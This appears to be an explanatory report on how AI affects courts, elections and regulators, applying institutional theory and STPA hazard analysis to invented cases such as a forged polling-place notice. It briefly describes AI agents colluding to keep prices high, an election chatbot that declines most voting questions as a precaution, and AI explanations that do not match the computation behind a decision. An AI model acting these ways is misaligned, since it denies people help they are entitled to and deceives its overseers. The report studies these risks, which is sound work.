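# Applying safety analysis to courts, elections and regulators exposed to AI

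## What do courts, elections and regulators do, and how does AI reach them?

Courts settle disputes, elections decide who holds office, and regulators turn broad statutes into detailed requirements for firms and individuals. Much of this work is done through language, including complaints and briefs, campaign messages, public comments on draft rules, and written reasons for decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce fluent language cheaply can therefore affect this work, as can the systems that officials use to sort, summarise and decide.

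Safety analysis comes from engineering. An analyst decides which outcomes a system must prevent, works out how they could still happen, and looks for controls that would stop them. AI safety researchers have mostly studied whether the AI system itself behaves well. The same analysis can start from the institution, with its people, deadlines and legal duties, and treat AI as one of the things that affect it.

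### Institutions and organisations

Social scientists usually use "institution" to mean something less tangible than the everyday sense of a body with staff and a building. In *Institutions* (1991), the economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic, and social interaction". He included formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs and codes of conduct. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), North described institutions as the rules of the game and organisations as the players. He counted political parties, city councils, the Senate and regulatory bodies among the organisations. On that usage, the US Environmental Protection Agency is an organisation, while the procedure by which it and other agencies propose a rule, hear objections and issue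 a final text is an institution.

The line between institutions and organisations is less clear than many readers of North have assumed. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, pointed out that an organisation is itself a kind of institution, because it has its own rules about who belongs to it, who is in charge and who answers to whom. North essentially accepted this in correspondence with Hodgson in 2002, and explained that he treated organisations as single players only to analyse a whole economy.

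For courts, elections and regulators, we can define an institution more narrowly as a lasting set of rules and roles through which a society settles a kind of question. The organisation is the people who staff it. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, also describe a framework of roles and rules, and add that an institution has to keep its legitimacy while it adapts.

This distinction matters in practice because a court can keep its judges and budget while the rules that make it a court stop working. Hodgson argues that a widely ignored law is not a rule in the relevant sense, because a rule exists only where people habitually follow it. By that standard, if agencies stopped reading public comments on regulations, the right to comment would remain a law but cease to be an institution. Hodgson also observes that technology makes new rules possible, since nobody could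 require a signature on a paper contract before writing existed. Rules can also depend on a technology's limits. For example, a court can accept complaints from anyone partly because writing one takes effort.

### Input, processing and feedback

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, urges AI safety researchers to evaluate whole institutions as well as single models. It divides an institution's work into three stages, which helps to identify where AI affects it. During input, people send the institution claims, preferences and information. During processing, officials sort these, weigh them and decide. During feedback, the institution communicates its decisions in a form that people can understand, contest and draw on when they next take part.

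The draft takes this scheme from two political scientists of the 1960s, Karl Deutsch and David Easton. In his essay *Berechnendes Regieren*, Seibel (2012) sees Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) as a break in the long history of modelling politics on machines, because it built its theory of the state on communication and control rather than on geometry and mechanics, as Hobbes had done. Easton took up the problem of overload. The New York Public Library's catalogue lists a chapter in his *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* on demands as a source of stress and others on regulating their flow.

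Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the links between the stages as important as the stages themselves. Input has to affect processing, and feedback has to be clear enough for people to spot mistakes and press for correction. An office that answered every letter on time would still fail if no letter ever changed a decision.

A civil lawsuit in the US federal courts illustrates the stages. The input is the plaintiff's complaint and the defendant's reply. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff files the complaint, serves a copy on the defendant and pays a fee, or asks the court to waive the fee if they cannot afford it. Processing starts with discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, followed by a final pretrial hearing, where the judge and the parties decide which issues will matter at trial. Either party may also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a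 trial. Feedback is the judgment, with the reasons for it, and the losing party's chance to appeal.

According to U.S. Courts, the overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, through a judge's order or a settlement. When the parties settle, they have in effect processed the dispute themselves, and the public may learn very little about how or why it ended.

An election runs on a stricter timetable. Eligible people register, candidates campaign, and voters cast ballots, which are the input. Officials have little discretion in processing. They check eligibility, count the ballots, compare the number of ballots with the number of people who voted, rule on doubtful marks, and certify the totals by a legal deadline. The feedback is the published result, which a losing candidate can challenge through a recount or in court. Unlike a court's judgment, the result comes without reasons. Voters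 have to rely on whatever evidence officials make available to tell whether the count was correct.

The campaign before the ballot is much less orderly. North described voters and politicians as exchanging votes for promises, with voters having little incentive to inform themselves because a single vote is so unlikely to matter.

For regulation, the example is again American. According to the Office of the Federal Register, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to give notice of a proposed rule, take public comments and respond to them in the final rule. The comments are the input. In processing, agency staff read them, decide whether to go ahead, and draft the rule and a preamble. *Rulemaking*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), describes the preamble as an explanation of the rule's basis and purpose and a response to all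 significant issues in the comments. Feedback is publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rule can take effect no sooner than 30 days afterwards, or 60 days for a "major" rule. The preamble gives commenters some evidence that officials considered what they wrote, and it gives anyone who wants to challenge the rule a set of reasons to attack.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the three-stage model a simplification. For example, an appeal is both feedback from one court and input to another. A campaign shapes opinions before anyone submits anything, so the draft treats belief formation as a social process in its own right, alongside the political processes that register those beliefs. The draft also does not assume that the stages worked well before AI arrived. Channels for public participation have long favoured organised and well-resourced groups, and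 the draft claims that AI can deepen this inequality by changing what it takes to participate.

### What current AI systems can do

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It can write, summarise and answer questions on request. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can carry out a task of many steps without a new instruction for each. Model alignment means making a model behave as people want. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) outlines one common method, in which people rank a model's answers, and developers build a scoring model from the rankings and then adjust the language model until its answers score well.

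The AI abilities that matter most to institutions are ordinary ones. As of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues judged that one person could use AI to generate large numbers of complaints, appeals or comments, each different and plausible, at almost no cost per item. They cite studies in which machine-written arguments were comparable to human ones and sometimes more popular with readers, and others suggesting that AI systems can persuade people more effectively than humans can. AI agents can also search, fill in forms and send messages over extended periods. Chai notes that as agents take on longer tasks, people inevitably check a smaller share of what they do.

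In *How AI Will Change Democracy*, a talk that predates the newest systems, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that AI would change democracy mostly by doing things that people already do competently. The difference would be in the speed, scale, scope or sophistication of the work, and a large enough difference in degree can become a difference in kind. A court that can work through ten complaints from one plaintiff would face a different sort of problem with ten thousand, even if every complaint were sound.

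### Three routes into an institution

AI reaches an institution when outsiders use it on the institution, when officials use it in their work, and when the institution comes to depend on its AI supplier. The following examples of each are invented.

Suppose a debt-collection firm instructs an AI agent to draft a complaint for every overdue account. Six thousand complaints reach a county court in a week, as many as it normally receives in a year. Each is accurate and in proper form, and the firm has paid every fee. The clerks still have to open a file for each complaint, and each person sued has to respond or risk losing by default.

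This is outside use, and it enters mainly at the input stage. Schneier points to a less obvious effect than the workload. Because suing is expensive, plaintiffs show the court and the other side that they take the matter seriously by filing a lawsuit, and that signal disappears if the cost drops to nothing. His prediction that it will drop that far needs some qualification, because AI lowers the cost of drafting but not the filing fees set by law. Any assessment also has to count the benefits of outside use. The same tools offer legal advice to people who could never pay a lawyer, and help applicants fill in forms and contest official decisions. In elections, outsiders who want to change the result by persuasion use AI on voters, and the election office may never see it.

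AI also reaches these institutions when their own staff use it. An agency receives 80,000 comments on a proposed limit for an industrial solvent, and its staff have a language model sort and summarise them. A dry cleaner writes that the recommended substitute corrodes a common type of machine. The model files her comment under "general opposition". No official reads it, and the preamble to the final rule never mentions corrosion.

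Here the fault lies in processing, but it also affects feedback, because the dry cleaner cannot tell from the published reasons what happened to her comment. Still, it is easy to see why governments would want to use AI internally. Schneier lists tasks for which they have too few people, among them deciding who is eligible for benefits, auditing contracts and hearing minor disputes, where an AI system might give the initial ruling and leave appeals to humans. He also recounts how, in November 2023, the city of Porto Alegre in Brazil enacted a law on water meters that a councilman had obtained by prompting ChatGPT. The councilman did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unchanged. The law may have been good, but the other councillors had no occasion to ask whether a machine-written bill needed different scrutiny.

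Suppose a county election office buys a chat assistant to tell voters where and how to vote, then closes its telephone line. Three weeks before polling day, the supplier updates the underlying model, which now declines most questions about elections as a precaution. Nobody in the county made that decision or can reverse it in time.

*The Last Vote* (2025), a framework for governing language models, addresses this kind of supplier dependence. It warns that when governments adopt a few firms' models for public services, they may hand consequential decisions to private companies that do not answer to the public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how a supplier or a foreign state can apply pressure through the supply of chips, the cloud services that run the models, and the models themselves. A government knows when someone denies or limits its access to chips or cloud services. Influence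 through a model can be harder to notice, because a government that buys the model also gets its developer's rules about which topics it will discuss and which requests it will refuse.

That argument relies on analogies, mainly with GPS and the SWIFT network for payment messages, and it identifies a possibility without measuring an effect. The draft itself contains much of the case against it. Buyers can often customise a model through instructions or further training, so the developer's defaults matter most in offices that lack the skill or the mandate to change them. Governments can also use their own machines to run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. They would then not depend on a particular developer or cloud company, though they would still depend on chipmakers. Someone in government would also have to decide which values the model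 should follow, and procurement offices tend to prefer vendors that offer support and a contractual guarantee.

One route can lead to another. An agency flooded with machine-written comments has a strong reason to use AI to sort them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues caution that any such system becomes a high-stakes filter, because its errors affect who gets a hearing. If the agency buys the system from outside, the supplier's later changes to the model can alter the sorting without any decision by the agency.

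## What would it mean for an institution to be aligned or safe?

AI researchers usually ask whether a model is aligned and whether it is safe to use. Both words can also describe an institution, but their meanings change. Unlike a model, a court or regulator also needs people to accept its right to decide, because its decisions bind them even if they never chose to consult it.

An institution is aligned if it serves the people it answers to. It is safe if it avoids a specified set of losses even under stress, such as a surge in cases or a computer failure. It is legitimate if people, including those who lose, accept that it is entitled to decide. Each is a matter of degree, and an institution can have any one without the other two.

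### Three versions of one court

A city council might list the losses that its housing court must prevent in eviction cases: a tenant losing a home without a chance to answer, a case file going missing, and a ruling coming more than 60 days after the landlord files.

A court can be aligned in its ordinary work but neither safe nor legitimate. Suppose the judges know the law and the city well, and their rulings normally give landlords and tenants what the housing statute promises. The court is unsafe because a single clerk opens all the post. When she falls ill during a busy week, tenants' answers sit unopened and the court evicts eleven families by default. The court is illegitimate because the governor appointed the judges without the confirmation vote that the state constitution requires, and many residents therefore regard every ruling as void.

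In a second version of the example, the court has spare clerks, duplicate files and a tested plan for surges. Nobody loses a home without a hearing, and every ruling arrives on time. But a landlords' association has a large say in choosing the judges, who dismiss almost every complaint about mould or broken heating. Tenants know this and despise the court. The court is still safe by the council's standard, because the council never listed a wrong decision as a loss. Any claim that an institution is safe depends on a list of losses, and that list can be badly chosen.

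In a third version, the court is a century old and its properly appointed judges are widely respected. They have recently begun signing orders drafted by a language model without reading the case files. The model overlooks common defences, and the software that feeds it loses some tenants' answers. People still comply because they assume a judge has weighed each case. The court is legitimate in the sense that people accept its authority, but it is no longer aligned or safe.

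As this last version shows, acceptance can rest on a mistake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply a stricter standard from the sociologist Max Weber, under which coercive decisions are legitimate only if officials can justify them in terms that the people affected can inspect and contest. The respected court fails that standard, even though nobody has noticed yet.

### Risks to collective self-determination

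The same draft classes the dangers of AI for institutions as risks to collective self-determination. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this term to mean a society's capacity to form shared judgements about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. The capacity is partly social, because citizens have to be able to form, dispute and revise their beliefs without systematic distortion, and partly political, because institutions have to register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. AI creates a risk of this kind when it damages either part or weakens the connection between them.

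This standard is close to alignment as defined above, but it puts more weight on whether people can correct an institution than on whether its decisions are good. An agency that made excellent decisions but ignored all complaints would fail it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then sort the risks by how they relate to model alignment. Some risks are independent of it. A flood of machine-written comments can overwhelm an agency even if every comment is honest, relevant and within the developer's rules, because the harm comes from cost and volume. A well-aligned model could prevent this by refusing if one person orders ten thousand comments from it, but not if ten thousand people each ask for help with one comment, since each request is reasonable and no single conversation reveals the total.

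Alignment methods themselves cause other risks. One, mentioned earlier, is that a purchased model comes with its developer's rules. Another is that training models to give answers people rate as helpful and safe also steers them towards uncontroversial answers. The draft cites Padmakumar and He (2024), who found less variety in the ideas that models produced than in those of human writers. If many people write speeches, letters and briefings with a few similarly trained models, public debate may include fewer ways of describing a problem. The evidence that model output narrows is stronger than the evidence that public debate does, which the draft mostly infers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train for more varied answers, though the models would then be somewhat less consistent and safe.

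Better alignment could partly address a remaining group of risks. Suppose an AI system denies someone a benefit and gives a reason. The stated reason may not match the computation that produced the denial, so an appeal body cannot rely on it as it would on cross-examined testimony. Research that made models' explanations more faithful would help, but it would not give reviewers time to check millions of automated decisions or remove the trade secrecy that can keep a model's details from a court.

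### Did institutions serve people because they needed them?

These risks concern particular failures. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about why institutions serve people at all. Gradual disempowerment is its term for a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, which can happen without any AI system seizing power or conspiring with others.

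The argument starts from the claim that institutions have served people reasonably well because they could not function without human participation. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms needed workers. A historical version of the claim is that schooling and political rights made a country richer and stronger in war, so competition between states favoured democracy.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on institutions being aligned enough today to keep corrective feedback working. If they have overestimated this alignment, the rest of their analysis needs re-examination. Slave-holding states present another difficulty, because they depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people and gave them no rights. Being needed seems to protect people only if they can also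 withhold what others need from them, by striking, leaving, refusing to pay or refusing to fight.

The next step is a forecast that AI will offer a more competitive alternative to humans in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship. If so, an organisation that keeps people in those roles will be at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. This pressure is easy to see for a manufacturer but weaker for a county court, which faces little competition apart from private arbitration and cannot legally replace its judges at will. Courts and agencies are more likely to face it through budgets and backlogs, and legislators have more control over those than a firm has over its competitors.

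Kulveit and colleagues infer from these claims that institutions which no longer need people will have less reason to serve them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support this inference with research on rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from natural resources such as oil rather than from broad taxation. Such states tend to be less accountable to their citizens. This evidence is relevant because these governments did become less dependent on their people, but it shows only a tendency. Governments still pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because retired people vote, so rights and votes can evidently give governments some of the same reason to serve people that economic need does.

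It is harder to say whether votes would still have force if voters had nothing else to withhold. In the past, people who lost influence in one area could often use their influence in another. When economic elites captured political institutions, for example, mass mobilisation and the threat of unrest could sometimes restore the balance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that AI could weaken citizens' economic, ideological, military and political leverage at the same time.

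In the last step, these losses reinforce one another until they become effectively irreversible. Economic power shapes culture and political decisions, which in turn affect the economy. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He traces this to technological determinism, which treats technology as the main force behind social change and underrates how people respond to it. People also act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, a widespread expectation that AI will displace people could set off protest, new laws or serious conflict before the displacement happens. Jedlička calls such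 a break a social singularity.

Supporters of the argument could reply with an extension by Subramanyam Sahoo (2026), described in the *Preconditions* essay. In it, people delegate more to AI because humans are comparatively inefficient, then lose the skills they no longer practise, and so become less able to resist. Whether opposition arrives in time depends on how fast it grows and how fast people lose the ability to resist, and nobody has measured either. Jedlička uses historical comparisons mainly to suggest patterns. His criticism makes irreversible decline look less inevitable, but courts and elections would hardly be safe in a future of severe social conflict.

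A more modest version of the argument is better supported. When officials stop needing someone's cooperation, that person loses a way to influence them. A criminal jury trial needs citizens to turn up and agree on a verdict, while an automated system can issue fines without anyone's help. Replacing the jury would therefore remove a check on the state, even if the replacement were more accurate.

### Aligning institutions and AI together

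In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that making AI obey institutions will not be enough if those institutions can drift away from the people they serve. They propose aligning both AI systems and the institutions that shape them with what people value, at the same time. The "stack" is the series of organisations and systems through which people's wishes pass.

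Edelman and colleagues' main example is social media. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommendation system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. Every participant may pursue its own target faithfully while the user ends up scrolling compulsively. Edelman and colleagues also identify two other problems. Shared goals can become difficult to express, as when a debate about schools covers only test scores and nobody mentions creative or well-rounded citizens. Laws and other ways of renegotiating the rules can also take years or decades, which is too slow when technology changes much faster.

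They blame part of this on how engineers and economists represent values. A ranking of preferences shows what someone chose but not why, so it doesn't distinguish an addiction from a considered commitment. Written principles can be too vague to settle what to do. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could justify giving them, refusing, or explaining the underlying ideas.

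Edelman and colleagues recommend an alternative, "thick models of value", which set conditions on what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another and to the reasons for them. One such method, Moral Graph Elicitation, uses a language model to interview people about difficult choices. In one case, participants consider how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive, rather than collecting slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

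Edelman and colleagues present the project as pluralistic, because it constrains the form of values without deciding which ones people should hold. This is plausible for an AI assistant trying to understand a user, but less clearly true of an election. Edelman and colleagues recognise that people who contribute "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values" may be showing loyalty to a group or giving a short name to a complex position. Voters do not have to explain which they are doing, and an official who could discount votes as slogans would have enormous power. The method fits better in institutions that already ask for reasons, such as courts and rulemaking agencies. Edelman and colleagues note that law, unlike a bare list of principles, comes with precedent, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles.

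The proposal is also at an early stage. Its own comparison of approaches describes thick models of value as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It offers a good diagnosis of how goals become distorted as they pass between organisations, and a research programme for preventing this, but it does not yet show that any court, election office or regulator works better as a result.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses "institution" in a different sense from this report, to mean a set of rules for AI agents. The paper also argues that aligning one model at a time is insufficient, because agents that behave well separately may start to collude when they interact, for example by keeping prices high. It proposes controlling them through a "governance graph", a formal map of which agents may act, what monitors can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how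 reviewers handle the evidence. A companion paper applies the idea to pricing agents in a simulated market.

Rules of this kind could reduce some harms to the public, but they do not protect courts or elections as such. A thousand agents could follow every rule in the graph and still each file a lawful complaint in the same small court. Someone also has to write the rules, judge disputed cases and enforce the penalties, and the public would have to trust whoever does this.

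### Does AI damage institutions by design?

Hartzog and Silbey take a much harsher view of AI inside human institutions. In the latest revision of their article, from June 2026, they argue that AI systems degrade civic institutions and are likely to destroy them. Their argument rests on affordances, meaning the actions that a technology's design makes easy or difficult. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. They think the harm comes mostly from AI working as intended, according to *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, a summary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

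In *Robby the Robot vs. the Little Platoons*, a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Horwitz (2026) sets out the three charges in more detail. Expertise passes slowly from experienced people to beginners, and this stops if beginners hand the work to a machine. Good institutions also have moments when someone can object or reconsider, and automation removes those moments. People who get used to highly personalised AI may also lose patience with human disagreement and with the roles and rules that institutions depend on.

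The first two charges would apply to a junior court clerk who no longer learns to analyse a case because a model writes the memo, and to a judge who no longer finds the flaw in an argument while trying to write it down. A more accurate model would not necessarily help, since people have even less reason to practise a skill when the machine is usually right. In *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the article, including how AI can undermine expertise through accuracy as well as inaccuracy.

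It is less clear whether all AI does this. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus admired the draft but hoped Hartzog and Silbey would add "Generative" to the title, because he thought the criticism applied to current approaches rather than to every possible form of AI. The revision keeps the broad title, although its abstract calls "current AI systems" a death sentence for civic institutions. Hartzog and Silbey also made the closing warning of their December 2025 draft conditional, predicting dissolution if no rules limited the spread of AI. Their interview with Rozenshtein covered the tension between this sweeping diagnosis and their more incremental remedies, and the case for tools designed for a specific institution. If such tools can avoid the damage, it depends on design choices that a court or agency can influence.

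In *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* (2026), Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, questions what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with. According to Horwitz, Perlman thinks they describe institutions as they ought to work and pay too little attention to how they work now. Without imperfect AI help, people who cannot afford a lawyer would often get no help. Perlman therefore recommends assessing AI uses one by one to find those whose benefits exceed their harm to institutions.

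Perlman's comparison is the right one for a tenant who has five days to answer an eviction notice, but it captures less of what worries Hartzog and Silbey. Although better answers from individual tenants would improve the court's alignment, a cost-benefit study of those answers would not detect clerks slowly losing skill or the public slowly losing trust. Horwitz suggests that the two sides use different decision rules. Perlman weighs costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking a precautionary approach, which makes sense if the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible.

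Which approach fits depends largely on whether a particular use of AI can be undone. A court can withdraw a faulty chat assistant next month, but if its clerks stopped learning to analyse cases themselves, it would need many years to train a generation who could. Perlman's method therefore suits the assistant, while the case for the precautionary approach is stronger for uses that could erode clerks' skills.

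Horwitz also questions whether AI is to blame at all, because he thinks people's commitment to institutional roles was already declining. He cites the 2020 revolt by New York Times reporters against the paper's opinion editor, who ran a separate division. He compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house that is already burning. If he is right, removing AI would slow the damage but not repair the institution.

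### Would institutions adapt, or better models solve the problem?

Some people expect institutions to cope without special effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues trace this view to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that complex societies adjust better through many decentralised decisions than through central design. Institutions did eventually adapt to the printing press and the internet by developing new procedures and forms of oversight. Planners may also misjudge what will go wrong and protect against the wrong threat.

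Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues answer that institutions may now have years to adjust, rather than the decades they once had. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argues that when AI development concentrates wealth, it erodes the political and organisational capacity a society needs to correct itself. They present this as a possibility, and evidence from past technologies cannot settle whether it will happen with AI.

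Another problem, which does not depend on speed, is that an institution can keep running by adapting in ways that make it serve fewer people. An agency overwhelmed by submissions might introduce complicated forms or charge for faster handling. The queue would shrink, but the people who dropped out would mostly be those with the least time and money. In the terms used earlier, the agency would be safer against overload but less aligned.

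In his criticism of gradual disempowerment, Jedlička expects societies to push back, through mechanisms that include organised campaigns and political conflict. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. On this account, people have to bring about adaptation themselves, so his criticism does not support leaving institutions alone. People may also want help from designers, lawyers and engineers.

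Other people put their hopes in better models. Alignment research can help. A model that refuses to imitate an election official's voice prevents one kind of fraud, and a less flattering model is less likely to harden its users' beliefs. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed version of this hope for legal institutions. It surveys research on designing AI systems to follow the law. For example, such a system would not make fraudulent claims when selling a product, even if fraud law did not formally apply to it. One attraction is that legislatures and courts make law through public procedures, whereas companies write most of the rules that models currently follow.

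However, Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound and say that it does not replace the regulation of AI companies. In the earlier example, the debt-collection firm broke no law when its agent filed six thousand accurate complaints in a week. Legal alignment also takes its authority from the institutions that make and interpret the law. If AI use weakened those institutions, even a law-abiding model would follow worse law. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore regard model alignment and institutional resilience as dependent on each other. In a democracy, it is largely up to legislatures, regulators and courts to decide what a model should aim for and to check that its developer has complied.

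### What if people disagree about an institution's purpose?

Calling an institution aligned assumes that it has something to be aligned with. A company can tell an engineer what its chatbot is for, but a public institution's goals can conflict. A housing court has to protect both tenants' homes and landlords' property, and people disagree about the balance. A statute may require a regulator to protect public health and also to avoid unreasonable costs. Voters want incompatible results from an election because most want their own candidate to win.

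The objection rules out reducing alignment to one score, but the idea still has content, because people who disagree about results can agree about how an institution should treat them. A landlord and a tenant may both want a judge who reads the file, applies the same law to each of them and gives reasons they can appeal against. An institution can be aligned with its mandate and remain open to correction by the people it answers to without sharing any one group's view of the right outcome. Defining the risk in terms of collective self-determination also has the advantage of allowing for disagreement, since a society needs that capacity precisely because its members disagree.

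People often agree more easily on which losses to prevent than on which goals to pursue. Supporters of rival candidates can agree that officials must not lose ballots, and both sides in a lawsuit can agree that nobody should lose the case because a clerk misplaced an envelope. A safety analysis can therefore start with these losses, before anyone agrees on what a perfect court or election would be.

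People who agree on which losses to prevent will still disagree at some point about which are worse. Strict identity checks at a polling station may stop a few ineligible people from voting and turn away some eligible ones. Almost everyone would count both an ineligible vote and an eligible voter turned away as losses, but they would rank them differently. A safety engineer can estimate how many people stricter or looser checks would affect, but has no special authority to choose between them. That choice belongs to legislators and the voters who elect them.

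## How is a safety analysis of an institution carried out?

Once people agree on which losses an institution must prevent, they still have to work out how those losses could happen. Checking the institution's parts one by one is worthwhile, but an institution can fail even when its clerks know their jobs, its software runs and its forms are correct.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate the problem with the car ferries of Washington state. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the devices disabled them during the crossing, even though no part of any car had failed. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

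Checking components separately works when each behaves the same way alone as it does in the whole system, and when there is no feedback between them. Public institutions seldom meet those conditions. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of software that predicts crime. Engineers can adjust the model until its outputs pass a test for bias, but testing the model alone would not reveal the feedback loop that arises when police use it. If police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers who use the model will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for training the next version.

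Leveson and Thomas wrote their handbook to teach System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. STPA treats safety as a matter of control, in which somebody has to keep the system within limits and needs the power to act and accurate information about what is happening.

### The four steps

The analyst begins by asking the people with a stake in the system which outcomes, called losses, they find unacceptable. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. Designers or operators must be able to influence a hazard. Engineers at a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material but not which way the wind blows, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with no more than seven to ten hazards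 and leaving the word "unsafe" out of their descriptions, because it does not specify what to prevent. The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a map of who directs whom and what information comes back. Those who direct are called controllers, and they can be people, organisations or programs. According to Dobbe, a controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to change the system's state, a way to observe that state, and a model of how the system behaves. Engineers call this model the process model, and many accidents happen because it does not match reality.

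Dobbe applies safety analysis to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly because of algorithmic risk scores. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers should have modelled what a false accusation does to a family's finances and health. They could then have derived constraints to prevent that harm, including a proper legal route for families to dispute the accusation.

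In the third step, the analyst takes each instruction or decision on the map and asks when it would create a hazard. A controller may fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or continue for too long or not long enough. The analyst has to describe the context of each hazardous action, because designers would never include an action that was always dangerous. Braking, for example, is necessary when an aircraft lands but dangerous when it takes off.

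The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Some concern the controller, who may have poor instructions or a mistaken understanding of events. Others start with a correct decision that somebody fails to carry out or that has no effect.

### A false notice about a polling place

The following case is invented, but voters have received real deceptive messages, such as the robocalls imitating Joe Biden that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. At 6 p.m. the day before an election, 3,000 voters in one precinct receive a text message with the county's seal. It says that a burst pipe has closed their polling place, Lincoln School, and that they should vote at the fairgrounds nine miles away. A voice message follows, in a voice much like the county election director's. Someone made both messages with AI. Lincoln School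 will open as planned, from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m.

The election office wants to prevent two losses: eligible people missing their chance to vote, and voters no longer believing its genuine announcements. The forger is outside the system, like the wind at the nuclear plant, but the office can influence whether voters have correct information in time to use it and whether they can tell real notices from fake ones. The hazards are therefore that voters lack that information in time or cannot tell the notices apart.

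The state's chief election official is at the top of the control structure and gives the county binding procedures. The county election director and her communications officer are below. The director authorises public notices and instructs the poll workers at Lincoln School, and the communications officer sends the notices through the county website, a text-alert contractor and local radio. Voters are at the bottom, and the county office can inform them but cannot make them listen. Telephone companies and social media platforms belong at the side, because the office can ask them to block the forgery but cannot order them to.

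The county gets feedback when voters call its hotline and when poll workers report turnout. Drawing these links shows a gap in this feedback. Voters who believe the notice will go to the fairgrounds, where the office has no staff, while the poll workers at Lincoln School will notice only that turnout is low that morning. A county that had closed its telephone line, like the county in the earlier example of supplier dependence, would have even less information.

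The control action that matters most here is "issue a correction". It can create a hazard in each of the following ways.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Why it is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The director issues no correction while the false notice is circulating. | Voters go on believing that their polling place has moved. |
| Wrong | The communications officer sends a correction with the wrong address, or denies a move that has really happened. | The office itself misdirects voters, who then have reason to doubt its next message. |
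| Late | The director waits until noon on election day to issue the correction. | People who went to the fairgrounds before work may be unable to reach Lincoln School before it closes. |
| Stopped too soon | The office removes the correction at 9 a.m. although people are still forwarding the false notice. | Afternoon and evening voters see the forgery without the correction. |

Each row can be reversed to give a safety requirement:

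- The office must issue a correction whenever it confirms that a false notice about voting is circulating. A named deputy must have the authority and the passwords to do so if the director is unavailable.
- A second official must compare every correction with the current list of polling places before it goes out.
- The correction must go out within 30 minutes of the first credible report, at any hour from the day before the election until the polls close.
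- The office must keep the correction on its website, and repeat it through its other channels, until voting ends.

The 30-minute limit is a choice that the office would need to test. It also conflicts with the second check, which takes time. The office could reduce the conflict by drafting a correction in advance and giving both officials access to the same up-to-date list.

Loss scenarios lead to further requirements. Suppose twelve voters ring the hotline that evening, but four operators take the calls and each records theirs as routine questions. The director issues no correction because nobody has told her one is needed. Operators therefore need to report any call about a changed polling place to one person, who can see the pattern. Sending a staff member to the fairgrounds would give the office the other information it lacks.

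The director might also do everything correctly and still fail to convince voters. Since the forgery came by text message, some people will distrust a correction that arrives the same way, and the forger can send another message calling the correction a fake. Voters need a source they knew about before the forgery, such as a web address and telephone number printed on their registration cards.

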